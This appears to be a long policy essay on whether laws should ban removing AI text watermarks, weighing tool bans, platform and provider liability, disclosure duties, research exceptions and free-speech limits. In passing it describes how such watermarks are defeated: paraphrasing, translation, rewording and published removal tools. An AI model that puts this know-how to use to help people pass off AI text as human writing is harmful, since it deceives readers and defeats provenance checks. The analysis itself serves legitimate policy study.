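Suppose a car covers 80,000 miles in three years, and the only official odometer reading dates from its first sale. A dealer can roll the odometer back to 30,000 without contradicting any record. If inspectors recorded 27,000 miles after the first year and 54,000 after the second, any rollback below 54,000 would contradict the second reading. One state told NHTSA that verified readings at each registration renewal made it "extremely difficult" to roll back an odometer undetected.

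A journal could similarly test every manuscript for watermarks when it arrives and keep the dated results. If the first version had a watermark and the revised one didn't, the editor could ask why. A court could require lawyers to keep any AI drafts used to prepare a filing, and a company could require the same for its annual report. In these settings, the document has a known author and the institution can refuse to accept it.

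But these checks may come too late. A new car's mileage is recorded before anyone has much reason to change it, whereas a dishonest author can remove the watermark before anyone else sees the manuscript. The journal's first test would then find no watermark, and there would be no earlier result to contradict it. The journal would have to get earlier evidence from the author's drafts or the AI provider's logs, and users can limit what a provider keeps.

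The critics' stronger reply is that the checks would achieve most of the intended effect without a removal ban. A journal that requires drafts and a signed statement about AI use can retract an article because the statement was false, without proving that the text had a watermark or that the author removed it with ill intent. The odometer law supports this argument, because a seller who knowingly writes a false mileage on the title breaks the law even if somebody else turned the odometer back.

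NHTSA's experience also suggests that checks can work through people who did nothing wrong. When the agency wrote to the victims of one fraud in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, the auction company that had sold the cars to dealers settled with all 398 buyers for $1.4 million, although it wasn't responsible for the tampering. The agency found that such letters made retail dealers more careful about the cars they bought.

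A ban on removal could still cover people who never make a statement to the reader. Suppose a ghostwriter promises a company a report written without AI, generates it with Claude, strips the watermark and delivers it. The company's director believes the ghostwriter and signs a declaration that no AI was involved. The director hasn't lied, and the company can sue the ghostwriter only for breach of contract or deception. A ban would let a regulator act against both the ghostwriter and whoever sold the removal tool. Heon-young Kwon, who wants South Korean law to cover removal, told Digital Today that legislators must choose the targets and scope of any sanctions carefully. A ban aimed at paid helpers and tool sellers would add more to existing law than one aimed at every author, although cheap tools for altering odometers are still easy to buy after decades of a similar ban.

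## Placing liability on people who can be found

Someone who strips a watermark at home is hard to catch, but others often play a part in the deception. A developer may have written the removal tool. An AI company supplied the text, a website hosts it, and an editor or lawyer may have put their name on it. Most of them are easier to find, and they may have a business, a licence or a reputation to lose. A law could make one of them accountable for the mark or the text.

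Holding someone liable because they are easy to find helps only if they can prevent the harm. A regulator could fine the maker of the keyboard on which someone typed a fake review, but that wouldn't prevent fake reviews, because keyboard makers can't tell what their customers type.

### Kraakman's theory of gatekeepers

In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Kraakman (1986) examined when it makes sense to penalise a third party. He used "gatekeeper liability" to mean penalties on private parties who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it.

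Auditors are a typical example. A company that wants to sell shares to the public needs an auditor to sign its accounts. If the auditor sees that the figures are false and refuses to sign, the sale usually collapses, even though nobody has punished the directors. A law that makes auditors liable for signing false accounts gives them a reason to check the figures closely and to refuse if they are false.

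Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions that Kraakman set for such a rule:

- The misconduct is serious, and workable penalties on the wrongdoers don't deter it.
- The gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
- They can and will stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoers would prefer to go elsewhere.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

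Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent people, such as honest companies that pay more for their audits.

Watermark removal meets these conditions only in part. The earlier calculations suggest that penalties on individual removers probably deter few of them, but a disguised homework essay is far less serious than a false set of accounts. The hardest condition to meet is that wrongdoers can't go elsewhere. A company needs an auditor to sell its shares, but a writer who can't get a removal tool can ask a chatbot for a paraphrase or start with a model that doesn't watermark its text.

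Gatekeepers also differ in how much they can do. In Kraakman's terms, a whistleblower reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who show simple warning signs, and a chaperone watches a client closely over a long relationship. A newspaper editor can act as a chaperone to a staff writer. Someone who sells a removal tool for a few dollars knows nothing about the buyers and could hardly act even as a bouncer.

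A gatekeeper that is liable only for what it knows may avoid learning about problems. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) calls this a "head-in-the-sand" approach and discusses a proposal to prevent it. Gatekeepers would have to act on weaker signs of trouble, before their ties to a client grew too strong. Those who reported and kept acting in good faith would be immune from later claims.

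### Tool makers and the case of August 2026

A ban on removal tools could let a regulator bring one case against a seller instead of thousands against users. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $5 for a removal tool, so the seller earns $50,000. If a regulator has an even chance of imposing a $200,000 fine, the seller's expected loss is $100,000, twice the earnings, so a sensible seller would close the business. But if 9,000 of the customers then find a free tool or ask a chatbot to rewrite their text, the ban stops only 1,000 people from removing watermarks.

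The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* reports that Guillaume Meyer, the Paris entrepreneur who objected to the watermark, released a free, open-source remover within days of Anthropic announcing its text watermark. He said the first version took him about five hours. More than 14,000 GitHub users starred the project, and at least two other developers published their own removers.

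A star is roughly a bookmark, so these figures measure interest in the tool, not how many people used it or how many used it to deceive anyone. Meyer's tool also isn't guaranteed to remove the watermark.

Meyer would be easy to hold responsible, since he published the tool under his own name and explained his reasons to the press. But Edwards concluded that he breaches nothing in the EU's AI Act, because its marking duties bind the providers of AI systems, not third parties who interfere with the marks. However, the maker of a tool that rewrites text with AI may count as a provider.

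Anthropic's contract with its users, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), is less clear. It forbids "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures". Edwards finds nothing in the terms that clearly covers a removal tool but thinks this clause could be stretched to cover one. According to The Next Web, Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University sees nothing that prohibits making or sharing such tools.

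Kollnig's reading seems slightly better. The clause appears in a sentence about interfering with Anthropic's "Services", and the terms treat Claude's output as separate from those. A person who edits a copied answer in a word processor isn't obviously interfering with a service. The terms also prohibit using Claude's output "to deceive any person", or helping someone else do so. A developer with a Claude account who advertised a remover to cheating students would therefore be at more risk than Meyer, who says he doesn't want to enable fraud.

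Even if Meyer broke the terms, Anthropic might not act. It could suspend his account or sue him for breach of contract, and Edwards calls that a plausible threat because everyone knows who he is. But she very much doubts the company wants the extra online hostility a lawsuit would bring. A developer who never opened an account has no contract to breach.

Edwards also considers section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which she says makes it a crime to make or sell a tool "likely" to assist hacking or an attack that floods a website with traffic. The offence requires intent, which she expects to be hard to prove. Under official guidance, prosecutors should also consider whether a case is in the public interest, a safeguard for security researchers. She suspects a developer's claim to be acting in the public interest would carry less weight if the tool made money.

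She thinks removal tools probably aren't illegal hacking tools, because every text editor strips metadata. Section 3A fits text watermarks even less well, because someone who rewrites a document on their own laptop doesn't access anyone else's computer.

A new law could ban removal tools directly, and one developer's reaction to a Californian bill suggests that this would deter some app developers. In 2024 the state's legislature considered but did not pass AB 3211, a bill on marking AI content. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI commented that they had made an app to remove AI marks from photographs, because a minor edit in Photoshop or Lightroom could get a picture labelled "Made with AI". The reader thought the bill would prohibit all such apps and expected to have to "kill the app".

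That is one comment about a bill that failed, and it doesn't show whether the developer would have withdrawn the app. But people who read bills and plan to obey them are the easiest to deter, and this developer was apparently helping photographers avoid a misleading label.

### How section 1201 has fared

Since 1998, Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act has prohibited selling or distributing tools for breaking digital locks, such as the encryption on a DVD. The ban covers a tool if its maker designed it mainly to break such a lock, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that purpose. It probably doesn't cover text watermark removers, because a watermark doesn't stop anyone from reading or copying the text. But courts have more than 25 years of experience with this ban.

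Copyright owners have successfully sued companies that sell tools openly. 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops until it lost in court and closed in 2004. In 2024 the makers of Yuzu, a program that let people play Nintendo Switch games on other devices, agreed to pay Nintendo $2.4 million and stop distributing it.

Removing the tools from circulation has been much harder. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, helped release a short program called DeCSS that unlocked DVDs. He was outside the reach of American law, and a Norwegian court later acquitted him. Film studios won an order under section 1201 that barred the magazine *2600* from posting the program or linking to it, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. By then, many other websites had copied the program. Weeks after Yuzu's makers settled, Nintendo asked GitHub to take down more than 8,000 copies of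 the code.

File-sharing followed the same pattern under a different copyright rule. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software and encouraged customers to infringe copyright with it. Zittrain observed that the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution and use of such software. Newer programs no longer needed a central website or service that a court could shut down, and he predicted that lawmakers would therefore turn to the programmers who wrote them. A watermark remover is similar, since anyone can copy and run it without its programmer's help.

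Proving the maker's state of mind can also be difficult. The Russian company ElcomSoft sold a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's electronic books, and American prosecutors charged it under section 1201. The jury acquitted the company in 2002 because the criminal offence requires a wilful violation and the jurors weren't convinced that ElcomSoft had meant to break the law.

Companies have also used Section 1201 against people who had nothing to do with piracy. Chamberlain, which makes garage-door openers, sued a rival that sold a compatible remote control, and Lexmark sued a supplier of chips for refilled printer cartridges. Both lost on appeal in 2004, but only after the defendants had paid for years of litigation. A badly drafted ban on watermark removers could let an AI company threaten the seller of a grammar checker with a similar lawsuit.

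Exemptions for users don't fully solve that problem. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress allows certain people to bypass digital locks for lawful purposes, but the Librarian can't exempt anyone from the ban on selling tools. People may therefore be allowed to bypass a lock but have no lawful product for doing so. A watermark law that exempted researchers from the removal offence would also have to let someone supply them with tools.

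### Platforms

Platforms can find removal tools far more easily than they can find texts whose watermarks have been removed. A shop or video site can search its own listings for "watermark remover" and have moderators read the descriptions. Chinese platforms could have used such searches to find the removal tutorials and software that the regulator named in February 2026. Sellers can rename the product a "style improver", but then fewer people who want to remove a watermark will find it.

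To a platform, a post whose watermark has been stripped looks like any other post without one. Even to find the watermarks that survived, the platform would need a detector for every AI company's key. Edwards cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 that found no major platform had begun filtering content by watermark. If lawmakers fined platforms for carrying stripped text, platforms could comply only by relying on style-based detectors, which would lead them to take down some human writing.

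Two early American internet defamation cases, both described by Zittrain, suggest how a platform might avoid responsibility. In 1991 a court excused the online service CompuServe for a newsletter in its data library, because the court believed that CompuServe couldn't screen uploads and had no reason to know what the newsletter said. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy, which advertised itself as family-friendly and screened messages, as a publisher responsible for what its users wrote. Prodigy's efforts to keep its service clean had increased its liability. Congress reversed the effect of that ruling in 1996.

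A rule that penalised platforms for stripped text they knew about could also discourage them from running detectors, because a platform that never ran one would not know of any stripped text. The rule could instead require platforms to act when someone reports a removal tool and gives its address. A platform would then need to check only the reported listing, and could not claim afterwards that it didn't know about the tool.

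Some platforms already have their own reasons to detect AI writing. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026) notes that LinkedIn has begun to make such content less prominent and lets users report posts as "Seems like AI slop". These measures may reduce the need for liability, but they also give people who post AI text a reason to hide its origin.

The law firm Slaughter and May describes a harder case. A provider's mark is robust, but a bad actor removes it from a deepfake anyway, and a platform spreads the result widely. It isn't clear under EU law whether the provider is liable for the failure of its mark, the platform for carrying the content, or both. Each could argue that the other is to blame, which is a good reason for legislators to settle the question before they add penalties.

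### Providers and their contracts

An AI company sees more than a platform does, but only until the user copies the text out of its system. It may notice a request for 400 fake testimonials or for a version of an essay that detectors won't flag. If an investigator later sends the company a suspicious article, the watermark won't identify the customer who generated it.

Providers can act under their contracts much faster than a court could. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on 12 November, covers everyone who submits material to Claude, including people who reach it through another company's product. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the person, limit their use, or suspend or end their access. It doesn't have to prove intent, or even that the violation occurred.

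The policy has also become more specific about deception. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. A new section combines the rules against such campaigns, political or commercial, and covers attempts to hide who is behind a message. Under these rules, someone who used Claude to run fake news sites could lose their account even if they removed no watermarks.

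Losing an account is a mild punishment for anyone who can open another or switch to another company, such as a student with several other chatbots to choose from. It matters more to a marketing agency whose staff all work in Claude, or to a software company that has built its product on the model.

A legislature could go further and require providers to police their customers. Regulators in several industries already make large firms police the businesses they deal with (Van Loo, 2020, *The New Gatekeepers*). The firms must include a right to inspect in their contracts, look for violations, and pressure or punish businesses that break the rules. This can help a regulator with little money, but Van Loo warns that a badly designed scheme gives companies broad authority with no accountability.

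That warning applies strongly to AI companies. If a provider had to pay whenever a customer hid the origin of a text, it would have a reason to read private conversations and close accounts on weak evidence, since losing one subscriber would cost it little. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) criticises traditional gatekeeper theory for treating the people gatekeepers control mainly as sources of misconduct and paying little attention to their rights. A novelist whose provider cut her off for asking Claude to make a passage "sound less like AI" might never get to explain herself to anyone who could restore her account.

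A provider could also add a clause against removal to its terms, as the EU's Code of Practice requires for metadata, and never enforce it. A regulator would struggle to prove neglect, because the provider can't see most removals.

### People who publish or sign

The person who publishes or signs a text is often the easiest to hold to account, because their name is already on it and they have something to lose. An editor can ask a writer for drafts, and a lawyer can ask a junior colleague how she prepared a brief. The law can therefore require people who publish or sign texts to disclose the use of AI, and penalise them if they don't, whether or not the watermark survives.

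For example, the federal trial court for northern Texas requires a party that used generative AI to prepare a brief to say so on the first page. A party that files a brief without this disclosure certifies that it did not use generative AI, and the court can penalise the party if that is false.

Suppose a lawyer there drafts a brief with Claude, and a paralegal rewrites it so heavily that the watermark disappears. The lawyer files it without the notice. Her opponent finds a quotation that doesn't appear in the case she cites, and the judge orders her to explain. She admits that Claude wrote the first draft. The judge can find that she broke the rule without learning whether the draft ever had a watermark, who destroyed it or why. The paralegal, who was only improving the prose, isn't at risk.

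A prosecution for removing a watermark would probably fail in the same case. The lawyer misled the court, but nothing suggests that she or the paralegal rewrote the draft to hide its origin.

In 2023, for example, a reader noticed the phrase "Regenerate response" in a paper in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*. It was the label of a ChatGPT button, which the authors had evidently copied along with an answer. They confirmed that they had used ChatGPT to help draft the paper, and the publisher decided to retract it because they hadn't declared this at submission. ChatGPT's text had no watermark at the time, so a ban on removing watermarks would have been irrelevant.

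The authors were careless, however, and the reader might never have suspected them if they had deleted two words. With a disclosure duty, nobody has to prove that a watermark was removed, but someone must still prove that AI wrote the text. Without an admission or a chat history, that proof may depend on a style-based detector.

The duty can put some of that work on the publisher. Under the EU's rule on published text, a publisher can omit the label only if it can rely on genuine human review. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, advises companies to document the review, because an informal one is hard to rely on if a regulator asks. A regulator can then start by asking who reviewed an article and what they checked, and a careful publisher can answer from its files.

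Publishers can evade this duty too. One might appoint a token reviewer who approves 200 articles a day, or make freelancers promise that they wrote everything themselves and never check. A rule that punishes only violations the publisher knew about would reward both practices. Rule 11 of the American federal courts is a better model. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, and must first make a reasonable inquiry. In 2023 a judge relied on this rule to fine lawyers who had cited invented decisions in a case against an airline. A similar duty would require an editor to ask questions when a freelancer who usually writes one article a week delivers ten.

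Some rules hold the publisher responsible for a deception whether or not AI was involved. The Federal Trade Commission's rule against fake reviews covers testimonials from people who don't exist, whether a person or a model wrote them. Barnes & Thornburg puts the maximum penalty at roughly $50,000 per violation. If each of the 500 invented testimonials in the earlier supplement example counted as a separate violation, the seller could in theory face a penalty of about $25 million. The regulator would need to prove only that the patients didn't exist and that the seller knew or should have known it.

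### Four designs compared

Legislators who want to discourage people from hiding AI authorship could write a law that targets watermark removal, the tools used for it, fraud, or failure to disclose that AI wrote the text.

| Design | What the authority must prove | Reach | Risk to the innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone removal offence | The text had a watermark, the accused removed it, and did so with ill intent | Anyone who strips marked text, but nobody who uses an unmarked model | High for editors, translators and people protecting their privacy, unless the test of intent is strict |
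| Tool ban | The product's purpose is removal, and the seller knew it | Sellers and hosts within the country, but not general chatbots or anonymous code | Moderate, mainly for researchers and makers of editing software |
| Aggravating factor in fraud | The fraud, and then a knowing removal that helped it | People already guilty of fraud | Low |
| Disclosure duty on the accountable party | AI wrote text that the duty covers, and the notice is missing | Named publishers and signatories, whichever model they used | Moderate, mainly for people who forget the notice or whose style triggers a detector |

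A disclosure duty requires less proof than a removal offence and can cover more texts. Suppose 100 consultants sell AI-generated reports that they falsely present as their own work. Sixty strip the watermark from a chatbot's text, and 40 use a model that doesn't add one. Investigators find chat histories or admissions that prove AI authorship in 30 cases, 18 of which involve a stripped watermark. They can enforce a disclosure duty in all 30. A removal offence could apply to at most 18. If evidence of both a watermarked draft and ill intent survives in a third of those, it applies to six.

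The disclosure duty must be narrow to keep its advantage. If it covered every email and homework exercise, millions of people would break it without thinking, and the authorities would have to choose whom to pursue. Because a court controls what lawyers file, it can define the duty precisely. A general law would have to specify which texts it covers and how much help from AI requires a notice, the question that Meyer and other critics say watermarks handle badly.

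Making removal an aggravating factor is the safest option for honest users, since nobody can be punished for a lost watermark unless they also committed fraud. Removal is also relatively easy to prove in these cases, because fraud investigators may already have the suspect's laptop and chat history. But the added deterrence is small. If a fraudster has a one in 20 chance of going to prison, adding six months to the sentence increases the expected time in prison by about nine days.

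The designs could work together in the case of the ghostwriter who stripped the watermark from a company's report. A disclosure duty would make the company's director ask how the ghostwriter had prepared the report, and a written lie in reply would help the company sue. If the lie amounted to fraud, a court could count the stripped watermark against the ghostwriter at sentencing. A tool ban would reach whoever supplied the remover, if that person was in the country and had sold it rather than published the code for free.

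None of the four designs would do much about an anonymous post written with an unmarked model, because nobody signed it and its author didn't need a removal tool.

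## What a removal ban costs lawful users

People who use a model only to translate or edit their own work may want to remove the watermark, because readers may conclude from it that the model wrote the text. A removal ban could punish these people even though they have deceived nobody.

### Marks on proofread and translated text

EU law does not require a mark on text that AI has only proofread or translated. The draft guidelines of May 2026 had still treated translation as a substantive change that needed a mark, according to the law firm Covington. A tool that both writes and proofreads does not have to mark text that it only proofreads (European Commission, 2026).

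Anthropic does not use this exemption. It applies the watermark at the model level, so Claude marks the words it chooses whatever the user asked for. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who have Claude clean up, translate or format a release that people wrote could mark it with an AI signature. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, contrasts this with the AI-written article that a publisher may run without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it. The contrast is slightly unfair, because an article that Claude wrote would lack only the visible label and would still carry the invisible watermark.

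Many proofread emails won't carry a detectable mark, as Anthropic acknowledges, because words that Claude copies from the user's draft add nothing to the surplus that a detector measures. Suppose each word Claude chooses itself adds 0.3 to that surplus, and the finished article has 1,000 words.

| What Claude does to the article | Words it chooses | z |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the grammar | 30 | 0.3 |
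| Rewrites the awkward passages | 300 | 2.8 |
| Translates it | 1,000 | 9.5 |

A detector with a threshold of 2.3 would almost always miss the first article, flag the second more than half the time, and flag the third almost every time. The translation scores as high as an article that Claude wrote from scratch.

Suppose a Portuguese nurse writes an essay about her hospital and has Claude translate it for an English competition that bars AI-written entries but allows translation. She worries that the judges will run a detector, so she rewords the translation until the watermark is gone. If the ban covers every intentional removal, she has broken it, even though EU law never required the mark. If the ban covers only deceptive removal, a prosecutor could argue that she hid Claude's part in the English text. She could answer that she kept the judges from wrongly believing that AI wrote her essay.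 Both would be right, and a court would have to decide which belief mattered to the competition.

Some American judges require lawyers to disclose any use of AI in preparing a filing, while others only want them to verify the contents, according to Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark*. A watermark in a brief doesn't show who developed the argument or exercised legal judgment. A lawyer who had Claude tidy her own brief might also reasonably want to remove the watermark before an opponent uses a detector to suggest that Claude did that work.

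### Whether honest users bear most of the cost

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, argues in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) that watermarks will do the most harm to people who use AI tools properly, though he has no sympathy for those who fear they can no longer cheat. He has AI review and edit his articles but doesn't let it write them. A watermark shows only whether someone used AI, not how, whereas a voluntary rating scheme he mentions has five levels. He expects people hostile to any AI use to treat a positive result as proof of cheating. Non-native English speakers and some disabled people have good reasons to use these tools, and he worries that the mark will group them with the cheats.

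In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the writer John Gruber expects dishonest users to run their text through a paraphrasing tool, leaving honest users with the trouble. He also believed that the EU's Code of Practice requires AI companies to forbid users from rephrasing a model's output. The final Code requires such a ban only for metadata, but a removal ban that covered text watermarks could do much of what he feared.

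Edwards answers that the exemption for standard editing means only that a provider need not mark such text, and that nothing in the AI Act stops it from doing so. She argues that if the law allowed marks only on entirely AI-generated text, they would no longer alert readers to text that AI may have manipulated. She blames social norms, not Anthropic, for what readers wrongly infer from a mark. Citing "caveat emptor" (buyer beware), she advises anyone whose reputation a Claude watermark would destroy not to use Claude even for part of the work.

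Mowshowitz thinks users can avoid the problem without giving up as much. They can ask Claude to find errors and then correct them by hand, which leaves no watermark, and they can test a text before they publish it. He also expects readers to get used to watermarks, and thinks people should generally have more information and decide for themselves how to react.

Correcting by hand is good advice for someone who writes English well enough, and Kevin Meyer already does it. It doesn't help the nurse, who needs a whole translation. Most writers can't yet test a text first, because Anthropic still restricts access to its detector.

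Both replies also depend on the law requiring marking without banning removal. A writer who dislikes Claude's watermark can now rewrite the text without explaining why. Under a removal ban, she would have to consider whether a prosecutor might doubt her reasons. Masnick's argument is therefore stronger against a removal ban than against the marking rule he was criticising.

### What a mark can reveal about a user

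Text watermarks from Anthropic and OpenAI don't identify the user. The European Commission also tells providers not to process information about a creator to mark their content, because the AI Act covers how content was made rather than who made it.

A provider could give every customer a separate key and test a leaked memo against each key. With the surplus of 0.3 per word, an unedited memo of 1,000 words contains enough signal to identify one customer among a million. A government outside the EU could require such keys, and a removal ban would then prohibit a whistleblower from removing the watermark that could identify her.

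Metadata marks can already contain a user's name. The human rights group WITNESS, which generally supports AI transparency rules, examines the danger this poses to journalists, human rights defenders and film-makers in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. In one scenario, which Masnick retells in Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026), a documentary film-maker's editing software asks for her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the software adds her account details to the signed record in every file she exports. When she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, the file still contains her name.

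She used no AI, so a ban limited to AI marks wouldn't stop her from deleting the record, but a ban on removing any record of origin might. The proposed COPIED Act protects such records in general, but she would probably be safe under it because she isn't engaged in a deceptive commercial practice. WITNESS also warns that, without any change to the C2PA standard, a government could require journalists to register their identity before their files can carry verified records. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes technical ways to connect the standard to commercial and government identity systems.

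Providers can mark a file without identifying the user. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* states that the record in Claude's files contains no identifying information about the user. If a user wants personal details in a file, Bontcheva and colleagues encourage companies to store them separately from the AI mark. The user could then delete her name and leave the mark in place.

### Why researchers have to remove marks

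Researchers have to attack a watermark to find out how well it survives. They generate marked texts, paraphrase or translate them, run the detector again and count how many marks it still finds. OpenAI's tests of edited texts worked this way.

The EU's Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to run such tests. They must check whether their marks survive paraphrasing, repeated translation, replacing individual words and deliberate removal. Bontcheva and colleagues also suggest that companies bring in independent experts to attack the marks. A ban without a research exception would make outsiders' tests unlawful while the companies continued to test their own marks.

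American researchers have already run into this problem with music watermarks. In 2000 an industry group, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, invited the public to try to remove four audio watermarks. A team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten reported that it had defeated all four. When the team prepared to present its paper in April 2001, it received a letter warning that publication could expose it to legal action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The team withdrew the paper and did not present it until that August, after the industry said it did not intend to sue. A court later dismissed the team's suit asking it to confirm their right to publish.

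Legislators can draft a research exception briefly or in detail. The EU Code's brief exception for good-faith security audits and research can cover new methods, but researchers can't be sure what it covers. Section 1201(g) of the US Copyright Act, which lets researchers break encryption, sets much more detailed conditions. The researcher must have obtained the copy lawfully, must need to break the encryption for the research, and must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. A court also considers the researcher's training or employment, how they published the results, and whether they informed the copyright owner.

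Those conditions would suit a university laboratory better than an independent developer such as Guillaume Meyer. Asking the company for permission also warns it about the test, and it may refuse. An exception for watermark research would be more useful if it applied to anyone who doesn't pass off the stripped texts as human writing. It would also need to cover sharing the tools and publishing the method, because other researchers couldn't repeat the test without them.

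### Free speech in the United States

The United States has no ban on removing text watermarks, so no court has ruled on one. A First Amendment challenge to such a ban would rely on principles that courts have settled in other cases.

The right to speak anonymously is well established. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them unsigned, and the state's elections commission fined her $100. The Supreme Court overturned the fine in 1995, according to the FEC, and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission*, the Court counted the breadth of Ohio's law against it, because the law applied even to leaflets that were true.

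McIntyre concealed her name, while someone who removes a watermark conceals the use of AI. The precedent is weaker here if the watermark doesn't identify the user, because leaving it in place doesn't make the user less anonymous. But the Court also reasoned that authors may decide what to include in a document and what to leave out. No court has decided whether that lets them leave out the fact that AI helped write it.

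Governments can require some disclosures, especially from businesses. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, courts are fairly lenient toward laws that require purely factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech. In March 2026 a federal judge applied that test when he refused to block a California law that makes AI developers publish information about their training data, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that he thought the law probably compelled only commercial speech. xAI, the developer challenging the law, appealed, and LawAI reports that the judge saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI could eventually win.

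Courts have been much stricter with laws that require labels on political humour. *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, 2025) concerned a Californian law on deceptive election content that exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer. The court found that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke" (AEI, *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*). On a phone, the notice could have filled the screen. In 2026 a federal court also blocked a labelling law in Hawaii (Standing for Freedom Center, *Court Blocks Hawaii Law Forcing “Fake” Labels on Satire*), and the satire site The Babylon Bee challenged another in New Mexico (The Washington Times, 2026).

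An invisible watermark doesn't spoil a joke, so these rulings don't show that a removal ban would fail. *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) may be a closer case. New Hampshire had punished George Maynard for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his car's number plate, and the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't make him display a message he rejected. But the Court didn't object to the registration number, which identifies the car. The government would compare a watermark to that number. A writer whose own essay carries a watermark might argue that it makes her spread a false statement about herself. No court has decided between these views.

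A ban that covered only deceptive removal could also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals on that ground. The government can still punish lies told to obtain money or other benefits, so punishing a student who hides AI use to win a scholarship is more likely to be constitutional than punishing a blogger who hides it out of vanity. FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues that states should first enforce their existing fraud and defamation laws, which already apply to AI-generated speech.

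Software can also be speech, as the appeals court accepted when it upheld the order against the magazine *2600*. It allowed the restriction because Congress had targeted what the program did, which was to unlock DVDs. A ban on watermark removers might survive for the same reason, but a text remover works by changing prose, and a judge might treat that as closer to editing than to picking a lock. James Padolsey built Declaude to improve style by turning AI-sounding text into plain prose, but Gruber notes that it would also strip the watermark.

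### Many removers and few cases

Suppose 200,000 people a year remove a watermark in breach of a ban, and the authorities can handle 100 cases, or one in 2,000. They might choose the most harmful cases, but they might also choose those in which someone has already given them evidence. That person may be a former business partner, a political opponent or an angry ex-husband who has an old draft and a reason to report the offender.

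People who break the rule openly are the easiest to charge. In the early 1980s, roughly 674,000 American men had failed to register for a possible military draft. The government at first pursued those who had written to say they refused or had been reported by others. One of them, David Wayte, argued that it was punishing him for his protest. The Supreme Court disagreed in 1985, because he hadn't shown that the government chose him for his opinions. A watermark law enforced this way would catch someone like Guillaume Meyer, who explains his objections to the press, before it caught a fraudster who kept quiet.

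Bias would be even harder to prove in watermark-removal cases. Since *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant who alleges racial bias has had to show that prosecutors did not charge similar offenders of another race. If a university reported only foreign students for removing watermarks, an accused student would need to find native speakers who had done the same, but their essays would look like any others. One safeguard might be to require prosecutors to ask whether a case is in the public interest, as Edwards notes British prosecutors must, though this would depend on the prosecutor's judgment.

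### Drafting choices and what they give up

Legislators can protect most lawful users, but each protection also helps some people who deceive.

| Drafting choice | Whom it protects | What it gives up in deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Protect only marks that the law requires | People whose own text AI translated or proofread | Accused people can claim that AI only polished their draft |
| Allow removal if an accurate note about AI use replaces the mark | Writers whose work the mark misrepresents | Detectors can no longer find the text, and some notes will be vague |
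| Let users delete personal details from a mark | Sources, activists and other private users | Investigators lose a lead to the person responsible |
| Exempt good-faith research, tools and publication | Researchers, including independent ones | Deceivers can copy the published methods |
| Require deception for money or another material benefit | Anonymous writers and people with private reasons | Unpaid propagandists escape |
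| Give a warning before any penalty | People who misunderstood the rule | The first offence that the authorities discover costs nothing |

An exception for people who disclose their AI use in a note would solve the nurse's problem. She could remove the watermark and write that Claude had translated her Portuguese essay. A cheat could use the exception only by admitting to AI use or by lying in the note, and a written lie is easier to prove than the motive for a rewrite. But the exception would not help the dyslexic employee who wants to keep her use of Claude private. She would have to rely on the requirement of a material benefit.

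A warning places little burden on an occasional user, but warning a professional instead of fining her could let her keep what she earned from earlier removals. If a freelancer nets $25 each time she strips the watermark from an article, and each article has a one in 100 chance of discovery, she will strip an average of about 100 before she is warned, and keep $2,500. Legislators could reserve the warning for people who weren't paid for the text, and fine sellers on their first offense.
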